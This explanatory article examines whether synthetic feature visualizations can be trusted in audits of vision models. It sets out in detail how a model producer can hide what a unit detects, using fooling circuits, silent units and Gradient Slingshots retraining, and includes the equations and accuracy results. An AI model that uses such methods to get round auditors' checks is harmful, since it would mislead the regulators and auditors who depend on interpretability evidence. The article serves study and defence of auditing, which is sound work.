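# Feature visualization as audit evidence for vision models: how far it can be manipulated and what an auditor needs

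## What is a feature visualization, and what would an auditor use it for?

Feature visualization produces a picture meant to show what one part of an image-processing neural network responds to. For the part of a classifier that reacts to dogs, the picture should contain something like fur, snouts and ears. Researchers have made such pictures since 2009 to form ideas about how vision models work, and some have suggested using them to test and audit models. The pictures need to be more reliable in an audit than in exploratory research, because the party that built the model may want them to look harmless.

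A vision model takes an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights set during training to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activations. A *unit* is a single neuron in a layer or, in a convolutional layer, a single channel, which consists of the responses of one small filter that the network applies at every position of the image. Much of the literature is about GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. According to Google Research's short announcement *Feature Visualization* (2017), GoogLeNet's early layers detect edges, and later layers build these up into textures, patterns and parts of objects.

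Units are convenient to study, but some of them make little sense to a person. The full article behind the announcement, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), also called *Feature Visualization*, shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Recent work therefore looks at combinations of units as well. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, define a *feature* as

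f(x) = v · g(x)

where x is an image, g(x) is the list of activations that x produces in a chosen layer, and v is a list of weights of the same length, which picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose a layer has three units and an image gives them the activations 2, 0 and 5. With v = (0, 0, 1) the feature is simply the third unit, and its value is 5. With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) it is a mixture of the first and third, and its value is 5.2. Either way the feature assigns one number to every image. A *concept*, by contrast, is something a person can name, such as "assault rifle", and the point of the picture is to find out which concept, if any, a feature responds to.

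### Activation maximization

The usual way to find out what a feature responds to is *activation maximization*, the search for the input that gives the feature its highest value, x* = arg max f(x). Searching a collection of existing images yields the feature's *top natural images*, while constructing a new image by optimization yields a *synthetic visualization*. "Feature visualization" usually means the synthetic kind.

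Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They searched for the input of a fixed overall size, ‖x‖ = ρ, that made a unit respond most strongly. Without a limit on size, the problem has no sensible answer even for a first-layer unit, which adds up weighted pixel values and so responds more strongly as the input grows. Their networks were small by later standards, with three hidden layers and inputs of 28 by 28 pixels (handwritten digits) or 12 by 12 (patches of natural scenes). They ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's response could have many separate peaks.

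Erhan and colleagues welcomed this agreement because a single dominant pattern is easy to display and seems to characterize the unit well. A decade later, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) listed the same convergence as one of the method's problems. A unit may respond to several distinct kinds of image, but runs from different random starts tend to return only one of them. The paper gives the example of a face detector that reacts to both humans and lions.

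### Making a synthetic visualization

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, treat the procedure of Olah and colleagues as the standard one. It begins with random noise, the *initialization*. A program feeds the noise to the model, reads off the feature's value, and computes the gradient: for each pixel, how much the value would rise if that pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the value,

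x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂f/∂x(t)

where ε is the step size, and repeats. Training a network uses the same machinery, except that training adjusts the weights to suit the images, while here the weights stay frozen and the image moves.

The procedure fails in this bare form. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early classifier AlexNet, and got an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise to strided convolutions and pooling, operations that shrink the image between layers and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say they don't fully understand the cause. Much of the work on feature visualization since 2009 has tried to keep the search from producing such noise.

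One remedy is for the program to adjust the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients are the strengths of the waves, of different frequencies and orientations, that add up to the image. Olah and colleagues scale them so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and also remove the correlation between colour channels. The program can still produce any image, but the direction of steepest ascent changes and less fine-grained noise builds up. In the notation of Bareeva and colleagues, q stands for the coefficients and η for the function that turns them into pixels, so the program now maximizes f(η(q)).

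The other remedy is to disturb the image at random before every step. Olah and colleagues pad it by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5% either way, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding off. A pattern that activates the feature only when every pixel sits exactly in place gains little from such treatment, whereas a shape that a person could recognize loses almost nothing. With r for the random disturbance, the full update is

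q(i+1) = q(i) + ε · ∇f(r(η(q(i))))

and Olah and colleagues ran it for 2,560 steps, using Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size as it goes.

A feature visualization is a local peak, not necessarily the highest, reached from one starting point under one set of search settings. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the Fourier coordinates only speed up the search or also change which peak it reaches. A researcher exploring a network can accept this, but for an auditor it means that the picture depends on the search settings as well as on the model, and that anyone who knows the settings in advance can prepare for them.

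A stronger way to get natural-looking pictures is to generate them with a second network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the program then searches over codes. The results look much better, but Nguyen and colleagues, like Olah and colleagues, point out that a detail in the picture may come from either the model under study or the generator.

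### Real photographs as the alternative

Top natural images come from a dataset instead of being synthesized. One runs the dataset through the model, sorts the images by the feature's value and looks at the first few, commonly nine. Nguyen and colleagues give four reasons to go beyond these images. The search has to cover a large image set for every unit; the set may lack the most informative images; a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch; and a group of photographs is not itself a description of what the unit responds to. The second reason matters most to an auditor. If a feature responds to assault rifles and the dataset contains no rifles, the top natural images will show whichever other things activate the feature most. A synthetic visualization doesn't depend on a dataset in this way, and the auditor can make one without the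 producer's training images.

Olah and colleagues concede that dataset photographs have an advantage over optimized images. Optimization produces an extreme case, whereas a dataset shows what activates a feature strongly, moderately and hardly at all. In one of their examples, using both sources identified a feature better than either would have alone. A single synthetic picture of the unit suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which made fur texture seem a better guess. The dataset images supported this guess, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

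### Pictures as audit evidence

Two documents are usually cited for the idea of using feature visualization in audits. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, cite both as proposals to do so, but neither goes quite that far. Nguyen and colleagues end their survey by suggesting that activation maximization might be built into "the testbeds for AI applications", in a sentence that does not mention audits. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) do discuss audits in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They expect interpretability to become a key component of audits in areas where human rights or welfare are at stake, and they ask developers and funders to support research to that end. But they mean interpretability as a whole, and they mention feature visualization only in an appendix, as one example of a way to characterize a model's internal components. They also warn that misleading explanations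 could create unjustified trust.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that feature visualizations would reveal a programming error that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network, while accuracy scores might not. When they trained a network on images with swapped colours, its visualizations had the swapped colours too. They also synthesized images that led a captioning network to output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and these images contained branches but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still put a bird in the caption. This is about the best example of the method's usefulness, because the visualization suggested a fault that nobody had been looking for and an ordinary photograph then confirmed it.

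An audit along these lines would have three steps. The auditor first splits the activations of one or more layers into features, which may be single units or directions. The auditor then interprets each feature by making a picture for it and giving it a label, such as "fur" or "assault rifle". The last step is attribution, which measures how much each feature contributed to the outputs that matter. This is necessary because a picture of what a unit responds to doesn't show what role the unit plays in the model. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google Research's follow-up to the 2017 article, addresses this gap by combining feature visualization with other techniques to study how a network reaches its decisions.

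The conclusion of such an audit depends on the labels being correct. If the attribution is accurate but a wrong picture leads the auditor to mislabel a feature, the auditor will report, for example, that a decision rested on a feature for mountain scenery when it rested on one for rifles.

An auditor might draw either of two conclusions from the labels. The first, "this feature detects X", concerns a single feature, and the auditor can test it by collecting photographs with and without X and comparing the feature's values. The second, "nothing in this model detects X", is much harder to justify. It covers every feature in the model, including directions that nobody thought to examine, and the auditor has to assume that any feature that detected X would have shown X in its picture. The evidence is that X appears in none of the pictures, so no picture gives the auditor a reason to run a test.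 A producer with something to hide would want the auditor to reach the second conclusion.

### When the producer controls the model

The *producer* is the party that trains or supplies the model. In the threat model of Geirhos and colleagues, the producer may alter the model in any way before the audit, while the auditor's method stays fixed and the producer cannot control its settings or its random starting image. Their example is a startup that wants to hide some aspect of its model's behaviour from a regulator. Bareeva and colleagues also assume that the producer knows the distribution from which the auditor draws the starting image. This is a modest assumption, because Olah and colleagues published their settings along with their code, so the producer can look up the settings of an auditor who keeps the defaults. Audits differ in how much of the model the auditor can see, from its outputs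 alone to its weights and training history.

Geirhos and colleagues say that such a scenario may rarely be plausible, and they offer their attack mainly as a proof of concept. That seems right for a researcher studying their own network, but it is less reassuring in an audit, which exists because outsiders cannot simply take the producer's word. Both Geirhos and colleagues and Bareeva and colleagues have shown that the manipulation is feasible, the former by adding components to a network and the latter by retraining the weights.

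Saliency maps, another kind of explanation, had already failed under the same threat. A saliency map marks the regions of an input image that mattered for one particular prediction. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took pretrained ImageNet classifiers and trained them further on the usual classification loss plus a penalty that falls as the saliency maps approach whatever the attacker wants. They could make the maps highlight the border of every image, or swap the explanations for an elephant and a fire truck. The effect held over the whole validation set, while accuracy fell by about 2% on the model's first guess and about 1% when any of its top five guesses counted. Their motivating example is a developer who finds that an income predictor relies on race and, instead of fixing it, adjusts the model until the explanation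 no longer shows the bias to the regulator. Geirhos and colleagues also point to Anders and colleagues (2020) on this practice, known as fairwashing. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) changed saliency maps by making small alterations to the input image instead of the model. These results did not settle whether feature visualization can be manipulated, because it describes how a unit responds in general and does not start from a particular prediction.

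Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if one can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal definition states a different condition. It requires two units, u and v, that have the same picture but behave differently. They write this as m(u) = m(v), where m(u) is the picture that method m gives for unit u.

Neither condition implies the other. A method that returns a grey square for every unit satisfies the formula but not the sentence, because nobody can change its pictures. A method that prints all the weights a unit depends on satisfies the sentence, because identical printouts always mean identical behaviour. It does not satisfy the formula, because one can often rescale those weights in ways that cancel out, which changes the printout but not the unit's behaviour.

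An auditor has reason to worry about both possibilities. A producer exploits the first by replacing a rifle detector's picture while keeping the detector working. The auditor then faces the second, because they see a harmless picture and can't tell whether it belongs to a harmless feature. If the producer gives the rifle detector exactly the same picture as another unit, both possibilities occur at once.

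To show that a manipulation has worked, an attacker or auditor has to measure the picture and the model's behaviour separately. Bareeva and colleagues measure the picture largely with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a common space, where a photograph and a fitting caption lie close together. *CLIP similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They compare the manipulated picture with the image the attacker wanted, with a text describing that image, and with a text describing what the feature really detects. If the attack succeeds, the first two similarities should be high and the third low. CLIP's mistakes affect these scores, which are more useful for comparing pictures before and after an attack than as absolute measures.

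They measure the feature's behaviour with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the feature has a higher value on a randomly chosen image of a rifle than on a randomly chosen image without one, with ties counting half. A feature with no bearing on rifles scores 0.5, and one that ranks every rifle image above every other image scores 1.0. If an attack leaves the score unchanged, the feature still separates rifle images from other images as well as it did before, even if its visualization looks different. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so doubling all of them would not change it. It also covers only the images in the test set, whereas the search for a synthetic visualization starts from noise and passes through images that no ordinary test set contains.

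## Can the picture be changed by adding components to the network?

A producer who can add components to a network can make a unit's visualization show almost any picture, with little or no loss of accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with two constructions. The *fooling circuit* contains a small classifier that separates photographs from the images that arise during visualization, and it switches a unit's output depending on which type it detects. *Silent units*, which require no classifier, are extra components that output zero for photographs and become active only at the very high activations that visualization produces.

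Both constructions rely on the difference between photographs and the images that the search for a visualization passes through. In the run that Geirhos and colleagues show, none of these search images resembles a photograph. The picture depends on how the unit responds to the search images, while accuracy depends on how the network responds to photographs. A producer can therefore change the picture without changing the accuracy, as long as something inside the network responds differently to the two sets.

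### How the fooling circuit works

A producer who wants to hide what a unit F detects can choose or build a second unit, D, with a harmless picture. The producer then tries to make a unit A that responds like F to photographs and like D during the search that generates the picture.

The circuit needs three more units to do this. E is the classifier, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a search image. B and C are gates: B passes D's value on or blocks it, and C does the same for F. Both gates use a large constant k and the function max(0, ·), which turns negative numbers into zero and is already a standard part of vision networks. A adds up whatever comes through:

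B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

With k = 100 and some made-up values for D and F, the circuit works like this:

| Unit | Role | Photograph | Search image |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | classifier | 1 | 0 |
| D | unit with the harmless picture | 0.5 | 12 |
| F | original unit | 8 | 0.4 |
| B | gate for D | 0 | 12 |
| C | gate for F | 8 | 0 |
| A | output | 8 | 12 |

On the photograph, B subtracts 100 from D's 0.5 and turns the negative result into zero. In C, the added 100 and the subtracted 100 cancel, so C outputs F's 8 and A outputs 8. On the search image, E is 0, so B subtracts nothing and outputs D's 12, while C subtracts 100 from F's 0.4 and outputs zero. A then outputs 12. The constant has to be at least as large as any value D or F can take, or part of the blocked signal could reach A.

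The gates also block gradients, which the search relies on. While C is at zero, a small change to the pixels leaves it there, so F does not influence the direction in which the program moves the image. The program follows D's gradient at every step and ends up with D's picture.

The manipulation depends on E classifying images correctly. If E classifies the photograph in the table as a search image, A outputs 0.5 instead of 8, and the network may give a different answer. If E classifies a search image as a photograph, the program follows F's gradient for that step, and the picture may show a trace of what the producer wanted to hide.

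Geirhos and colleagues prove that if natural images and search images never overlap, some neural network can separate them without error, so the circuit can make A equal F on natural images and D on search images with probability one. The proof covers any optimization algorithm and any distribution of starting images. An auditor who switches optimizers therefore has no guarantee of escaping the manipulation unless the new search passes through images that could be photographs.

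In practice, a producer has to train the classifier before the audit, on images from whatever visualization search they expect the auditor to run. Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 472,500 images from visualization searches. They sampled the searches at many stages, so the classifier also learned to recognize half-finished images. It classified 99.49% of test images correctly (99.66% of photographs and 99.31% of search images), even though the search images in the test came from units that had supplied no training images.

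They also tested the effect of changing the auditor's settings. They kept the same classifier and switched off all the random shifts, rotations and rescalings normally used in the search. The pictures changed substantially, but the classifier recognized them just as accurately. The generator-based search that Nguyen and colleagues describe would be a harder test, because its images look much more like photographs.

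### Swapped pictures and the Mona Lisa

In the first experiment, D was a unit already in the network. Geirhos and colleagues fitted the circuit to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, which has one unit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each unit then showed the picture of the class 100 places away in the list. The network's first guess was correct for 68.744% of photographs, down from 69.146%, and its top five guesses included the right class for 88.330%, down from 88.858%.

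One would expect these losses, of about half a percentage point or less, from a classifier that is occasionally wrong. When the classifier E misclassifies a photograph as a search image, every class score comes from the wrong unit. A producer with a better classifier would presumably see even smaller losses.

The swap would fool few auditors in the last layer, because they know which class each unit stands for and can see that the picture is wrong. It would be far more useful to a manipulator in a hidden layer, where units have no labels and auditors use the picture to infer what each one represents.

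In the second experiment, Geirhos and colleagues built D from scratch as a single filter the size of the input image, with the pixel values of a chosen picture as its weights. The filter multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results, so the gradient for each pixel is that weight. In the simplest version of the search, each step therefore adds a faint copy of the chosen picture to the image. The researchers used this method to make units display the Mona Lisa, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of terrier puppies.

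The copies are recognizable but distorted, partly because the search keeps shifting and rotating the image. Geirhos and colleagues also stopped each search where the result looked best, which for these three pictures was after 6 or 32 steps. Longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images. An auditor has no reason to stop that early and would probably see the oversaturated version, which still gives no hint of what the unit really detects.

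### Silent units and the activation gap

A synthetic visualization usually activates a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. This *activation gap* is expected, because the search can exaggerate a pattern beyond anything a photograph could show. A network can therefore use activation strength, rather than a classifier, to separate the two kinds of image.

To exploit the gap, a producer takes a unit with output y and places an extra component beside it, so that the output becomes

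ȳ = y + Δy, with Δy = max(0, s − t)

where s is the response of a new filter and t is a threshold. The producer runs many photographs through the network, notes how high s gets, and sets the threshold accordingly. Suppose photographs push s no higher than 10, while the search can push it to 60. With t = 10, the extra component adds nothing for any of these photographs, but it adds 50 at the end of the search. If y is 15 by then, most of what the program is maximizing comes from the extra component.

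Below the threshold Δy is flat, so at the start of the search it gives the program no gradient to follow. Geirhos and colleagues solve this by making the new filter a blend of the unit's original filter and an unrelated pattern at right angles to it. Because the blend contains the original filter, raising y in the usual way also raises s. Once s passes the threshold, the unrelated pattern starts to contribute to the gradient, and if it is strong enough it dominates the picture.

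They tried this on ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, in a randomly chosen intermediate layer. Afterwards, all 512 units in the layer had nearly the same picture, which resembled that of the first unit. The units still responded differently to photographs, and the network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy did not change. This meets their formal definition of unreliability.

Geirhos and colleagues say they can steer the pictures towards almost any image they choose. A producer with something to hide would choose a varied and believable set, because a layer with 512 identical pictures would make any auditor suspicious.

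The method also worked in an earlier layer, and in more than one layer at the same time. It still worked when the search began from a photograph instead of noise, which an auditor might try in the hope of keeping the search among natural images. The search still drives the activation far above its natural range, where the extra component switches on. Geirhos and colleagues report this last test only for silent units. The outcome is harder to predict with a fooling circuit, because the classifier should at first label the image as natural, and the program would then follow F.

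Geirhos and colleagues found that the activation gap was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to change the network's answer. One might expect this, because the output of such a network tends to change more gradually as the image changes. For some units, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualization did.

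They responded by lowering the threshold to a level that about 1% of natural activations exceed. The pictures in the layer again became nearly identical, but this time accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%. They did not build a fooling circuit into this network, but they checked that one was feasible. The classifier they had trained for Inception-V1 separated photographs from the robust network's search images with 99.19% accuracy. Robust training therefore makes silent units reduce accuracy slightly, but it does not prevent either manipulation.

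### Behaviour on unfamiliar photographs

Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show whether the manipulated networks still behave like the originals on other images. The classifier in the fooling circuit learned to recognize ImageNet photographs, and it might mistake other kinds of photograph for search images. The threshold for silent units was also set using a particular set of images, so an unusual photograph could exceed it.

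Geirhos and colleagues compared the predictions of the manipulated and original networks on two further datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO contains images of objects outside those classes. The silent-unit network's predictions matched the original's on all 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images and all 5,878 NINCO images. The fooling-circuit network's predictions matched its original's on 9,952 ImageNet-V2 images (99.52%) and 5,797 NINCO images (98.62%). For comparison, they cite 99.49% identical predictions on ordinary ImageNet images, although elsewhere the paper gives that number as the classifier's accuracy.

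The fooling circuit changed about 0.5% of predictions on familiar kinds of object and 1.4% on unfamiliar ones. The increase suggests that the classifier makes more mistakes as images differ more from its training data. Drawings, medical scans or screenshots might cause even more mistakes, but neither collection tests for that. But an auditor could not have found these changes by running the same comparison, because it requires the original network, which the producer would be unlikely to hand over.

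### Would an auditor notice the added parts?

Bareeva and colleagues object that an auditor could easily detect both manipulations by inspecting the architecture. They argue that feature visualization already assumes full access to the model's weights, so anyone who can make the pictures can also look at the layers. Extra components would be particularly noticeable in Inception-V1 and ResNet-50, which are standard designs.

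The objection is sound for the networks Geirhos and colleagues built, because a separate image classifier that reads the raw input and controls the last layer has no obvious purpose in an ImageNet model. The Mona Lisa filter is even worse for the producer, since an auditor who displays its weights as an image will see the Mona Lisa.

Silent units are less conspicuous because they consist of an ordinary convolution and an addition, both of which are common in residual networks such as ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues found that even an unmanipulated ResNet-50 had 156 channels, or 0.69% of the total, that stayed at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. One silent channel is therefore not proof of manipulation, although a block of 512 in a single layer would be reason for suspicion.

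Inspection is much less decisive when the producer designed the architecture, because the auditor has no published layout to compare it with and the producer can describe an extra branch as a design choice. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a trained network might already contain a unit that separates photographs from search images. The producer would then not have to add a classifier, which is the most conspicuous part of the fooling circuit, but they did not test this. They accept that detection is easy once an auditor knows which method to look for, but they expect producers to respond with new methods, much as attackers and defenders have done with adversarial examples.

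Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that the fooling circuit changes the picture of A but leaves those of D and F unchanged. If F detects rifles, an auditor who visualizes every unit will still see a picture of rifles at F. The manipulation can therefore support a false claim about A, but it can't by itself support the claim that nothing in the model detects rifles. To support that claim, the producer would need the auditor to skip F, perhaps by supplying a list of units to examine that omits it. Geirhos and colleagues leave a network in which every unit's picture misleads for future work.

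Geirhos and colleagues present the two constructions as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that both assume bad intent and that most developers mean well, but they don't think an interpretability method's reliability should depend on good intentions. In their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, and advise against using it for confirmation. An auditor who relies on it to certify that a model lacks some capability is using it for confirmation.

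Bareeva and colleagues expect the fooling circuit to reproduce a chosen image more faithfully than their own method, because the circuit can store the image in a unit made for the purpose. But a producer who adds such a circuit risks discovery if an auditor compares the architecture with the published design. That comparison will show no difference for Bareeva and colleagues' method, which only retrains the existing weights.

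## Can the picture be changed by retraining the weights alone?

A producer can change a feature's picture by retraining the weights alone. Bareeva and colleagues presented a method for this, *Gradient Slingshots*, at NeurIPS 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. In small networks, the new picture nearly copies the one they chose. In large networks, it shows only fragments of that picture or a similar scene, though this may be enough to mislead an auditor. The manipulation lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point, which is more than a fooling circuit or silent units reduce it.

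### Reshaping a feature away from photographs

Gradient Slingshots relies on the same fact as the fooling circuit, that the search for a visualization passes through images unlike any photograph, but it needs no classifier to tell those images from photographs. The search begins at a starting image and changes it step by step to increase the feature's value. Because photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, the producer can retrain the weights so that these steps lead from the auditor's starting point to a chosen picture, while the feature's values on photographs stay nearly the same.

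Bareeva and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose inputs are points on a plane. The training points all lie within 5 units of the origin, with one class filling a disc in the middle and the other forming a ring around it. The region they reshape begins around a point 25 units from the origin. After retraining, the network's output on the training points is largely unchanged, but a search that starts in the distant region now climbs to the point they chose.

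### Why the search ends at the chosen picture

The method starts from the slope that the producer wants. Let q be the Fourier coefficients of the current image and p those of the chosen picture. The gradient should always point from q towards p, and it should be proportional to the distance that remains:

∇φ(q) = γ(p − q)

where γ is a positive constant. The function with this gradient is

φ(q) = C − (γ/2)‖p − q‖²

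which has the shape of an upside-down bowl. Its peak has height C and lies exactly at the chosen picture.

The manipulated feature should equal φ in one region and the original feature everywhere else. This region has to contain every point the search visits. Bareeva and colleagues build the region from a ball around the expected starting image (the "slingshot zone"), a ball around the chosen picture (the "landing zone") and all the straight lines connecting the two balls (the "tunnel").

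They then prove a lemma. Suppose that the search starts in the slingshot zone, uses plain gradient ascent without random disturbances, and has a step size ε smaller than 1/γ. Then it converges to the chosen picture. Each step is

q(i+1) = q(i) + εγ(p − q(i))

so the image moves a fixed fraction, εγ, of the remaining way to p. A straight line from any point in the tunnel to p stays inside the tunnel, which means that the next step follows the reshaped slope too. The distance d to the chosen picture therefore shrinks by the same factor every time:

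d(i+1) = (1 − εγ) · d(i)

Suppose a one-dimensional search starts 10 units from the target and εγ is 0.1. The distance falls to 9 after one step, 8.1 after two, and about 0.05 after 50. The slope is steepest far from the target, so the first steps are the longest, which is how the method got its name.

The lemma holds for any height C. The search climbs from a single starting point and doesn't compare the peak it reaches with others, so it stops at the peak of the bowl even if photographs give the feature much higher values. Silent units, by contrast, depend on the activation gap.

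The lemma is about an ideal function, but a real network can only approximate it. Bareeva and colleagues appeal to a general theorem that a sufficiently large network can approximate such a function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a given network will produce that approximation. The same weights also process photographs and search images, so any change made for the tunnel will tend to alter the feature's values on photographs.

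### The two terms of the training objective

The retraining minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = α · preservation + (1 − α) · manipulation

The manipulation term draws random points from the tunnel and measures how far the feature's gradient at each point is from φ's gradient. A variant compares the values of the feature and φ instead of their gradients. It is much faster to compute, and Bareeva and colleagues used it for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They found it less effective in convolutional networks.

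For each real image, the preservation term measures how much the whole layer's activations differ from those of the original network, with a separate weight for the manipulated feature, which is most likely to shift. This is stricter than preserving the classifier's outputs. A network could produce the same outputs through different computations, and a new picture might then accurately show a new feature. Bareeva and colleagues raise this concern about ProxPulse, another retraining attack, which preserves only the network's outputs.

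The preservation term doesn't require labels or the full training set. For networks trained on ImageNet, between 0.1% and 10% of the images was enough. The researchers didn't have CLIP's training data, so they used a small sample of ImageNet photographs instead. This means someone other than the original trainer could manipulate a model, such as a company that downloads a public model and adapts it. One retraining run took between one minute and five hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the network, but finding a good balance between the two terms takes additional runs.

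### Results in five networks

Bareeva and colleagues mostly chose units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, so anyone can check whether the picture matches it. The table gives their results before and after retraining. The similarity scores are averages over 100 visualizations from different random starts.

| Network and images | Unit's class and chosen picture | Accuracy | AUROC | CLIP similarity to chosen picture |
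|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, handwritten digits | zero, cross | 99.67% → 98.98% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | cat, the word "FAKE" | 86.33% → 85.15% | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | gondola, combine harvester | 71.89% → 71.40% | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.64 → 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | wolf spider, Dalmatian | 76.13% → 75.13% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.69 |
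| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | broccoli, sea lions | 76.97% → 76.06% | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.50 |

The scores are hard to compare between rows because the first two networks use tiny images (28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels), and even their original visualizations have quite high CLIP similarity to the chosen picture. Judged by eye, these two networks produced the best results, with nearly perfect copies of the cross and the word. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that the first filters of such networks are large and numerous enough, relative to the image, to store the picture directly.

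An ImageNet network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and has no filter that could hold a whole picture. Visualizations of the retrained ResNet-50 therefore showed pieces of the target, a photograph of a Dalmatian with a green tennis ball. The dog's eyes, the fur pattern and the green are visible, but they aren't arranged as in the photograph, probably because a convolutional network responds in much the same way to the same parts in different places.

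For concealment, the producer mainly needs the spider to disappear, so the copy doesn't have to be perfect. CLIP similarity between the ResNet-50 picture and a text describing a wolf spider fell from 0.29 to 0.23. The new picture therefore matches the spider text no better than the original matched an unrelated text describing a Dalmatian, which also scored 0.23.

The evidence for ViT-L/32, a vision transformer, is weaker. Bareeva and colleagues describe its new picture as a rocky scene with figures like sea lions against a blue background, but the picture's similarity to the chosen photograph didn't rise. Its similarity to a text description of sea lions on rocks did rise, from 0.23 to 0.29, and its similarity to a description of broccoli fell from 0.28 to 0.25. That fall is small, and a person might still see some broccoli in the picture.

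To show that they hadn't picked an easy unit, Bareeva and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment on the first ten ImageNet classes. CLIP similarity to the Dalmatian photograph started between 0.49 and 0.57 for these units and ended between 0.65 and 0.72. AUROC changed by at most 0.01, and accuracy was mostly between 75.1% and 75.6%. The wolf spider result is therefore typical of this network's output units.

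They also found that changing the wolf spider picture mostly did not affect the pictures of those ten classes. The largest change was for the hammerhead shark, where average similarity to an original visualization fell from 0.95 to 0.82. An auditor who looks through the whole layer would therefore see ordinary pictures almost everywhere, whereas with silent units, all 512 units in a layer had nearly the same picture.

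Each retrained network in these experiments hides one feature. A concept like "rifle" may activate many features in several layers, and a producer who wanted to remove it completely from the pictures would have to manipulate all of those features. The experiments don't measure how much further accuracy would drop as more features were hidden. The drop might stay small if the features share most of their weights and the tunnels don't interfere, but each additional feature also makes the preservation term harder to satisfy.

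### The cost of a stronger manipulation

Lowering α gives the manipulation more weight. Bareeva and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a range of values to see what this does to the wolf spider unit:

| α | Accuracy | AUROC | CLIP similarity to chosen picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
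| 0.30 | 52.09% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.21% | 0.64 | 0.54 |

At 0.90 the retraining achieves nothing. At 0.64 most of the possible change in the picture has happened, and accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. Going down to 0.50 adds only 0.03 to the similarity and lowers accuracy by another 3.6 points. At 0.05 accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, and the picture no longer resembles the Dalmatian.

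The picture stops improving as accuracy collapses, and Bareeva and colleagues offer two guesses about why. Drastic retraining may create new peaks far from the target, where the search gets stuck. The network may also need its ordinary features to draw the target, because it assembles the Dalmatian from the fur patterns and eyes it already recognizes. If the second guess is right, a producer has an extra reason to keep the network working well, since a damaged network would be worse at producing the false picture.

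An auditor needs a baseline to notice the one-percentage-point drop in accuracy. The original ResNet-50 weights are public, so anyone can measure their accuracy, and comparing the weights directly would reveal the retraining immediately. But a producer who trained their own network can report 75.13% as its accuracy, leaving the auditor with no higher figure to compare it with.

### Network size and the choice of picture

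Larger networks are easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 versions of VGG, an older convolutional design, on the small images of CIFAR-10. The versions had four different depths and four different widths, where a wider network has more channels in each layer. The researchers then retrained each of them to show a goldfish as the picture of its "cat" unit. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

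| Depth | Width 8 | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 layers | −50.84 | −23.20 | −10.16 | −4.93 |
| 13 layers | −45.01 | −37.62 | −5.19 | −3.05 |
| 16 layers | −38.19 | −10.28 | −4.64 | −2.23 |
| 19 layers | −30.47 | −9.78 | −4.20 | −2.29 |

Wider networks also produced pictures closer to the goldfish. The LPIPS distance, which is lower for images that look more alike, was between 0.08 and 0.17 for the narrowest networks and between 0.02 and 0.04 for the widest. Extra depth also reduced the accuracy loss in most cases, but the deepest network didn't always produce the best picture. Bareeva and colleagues think this may be because gradients in very deep networks become erratic and make training harder.

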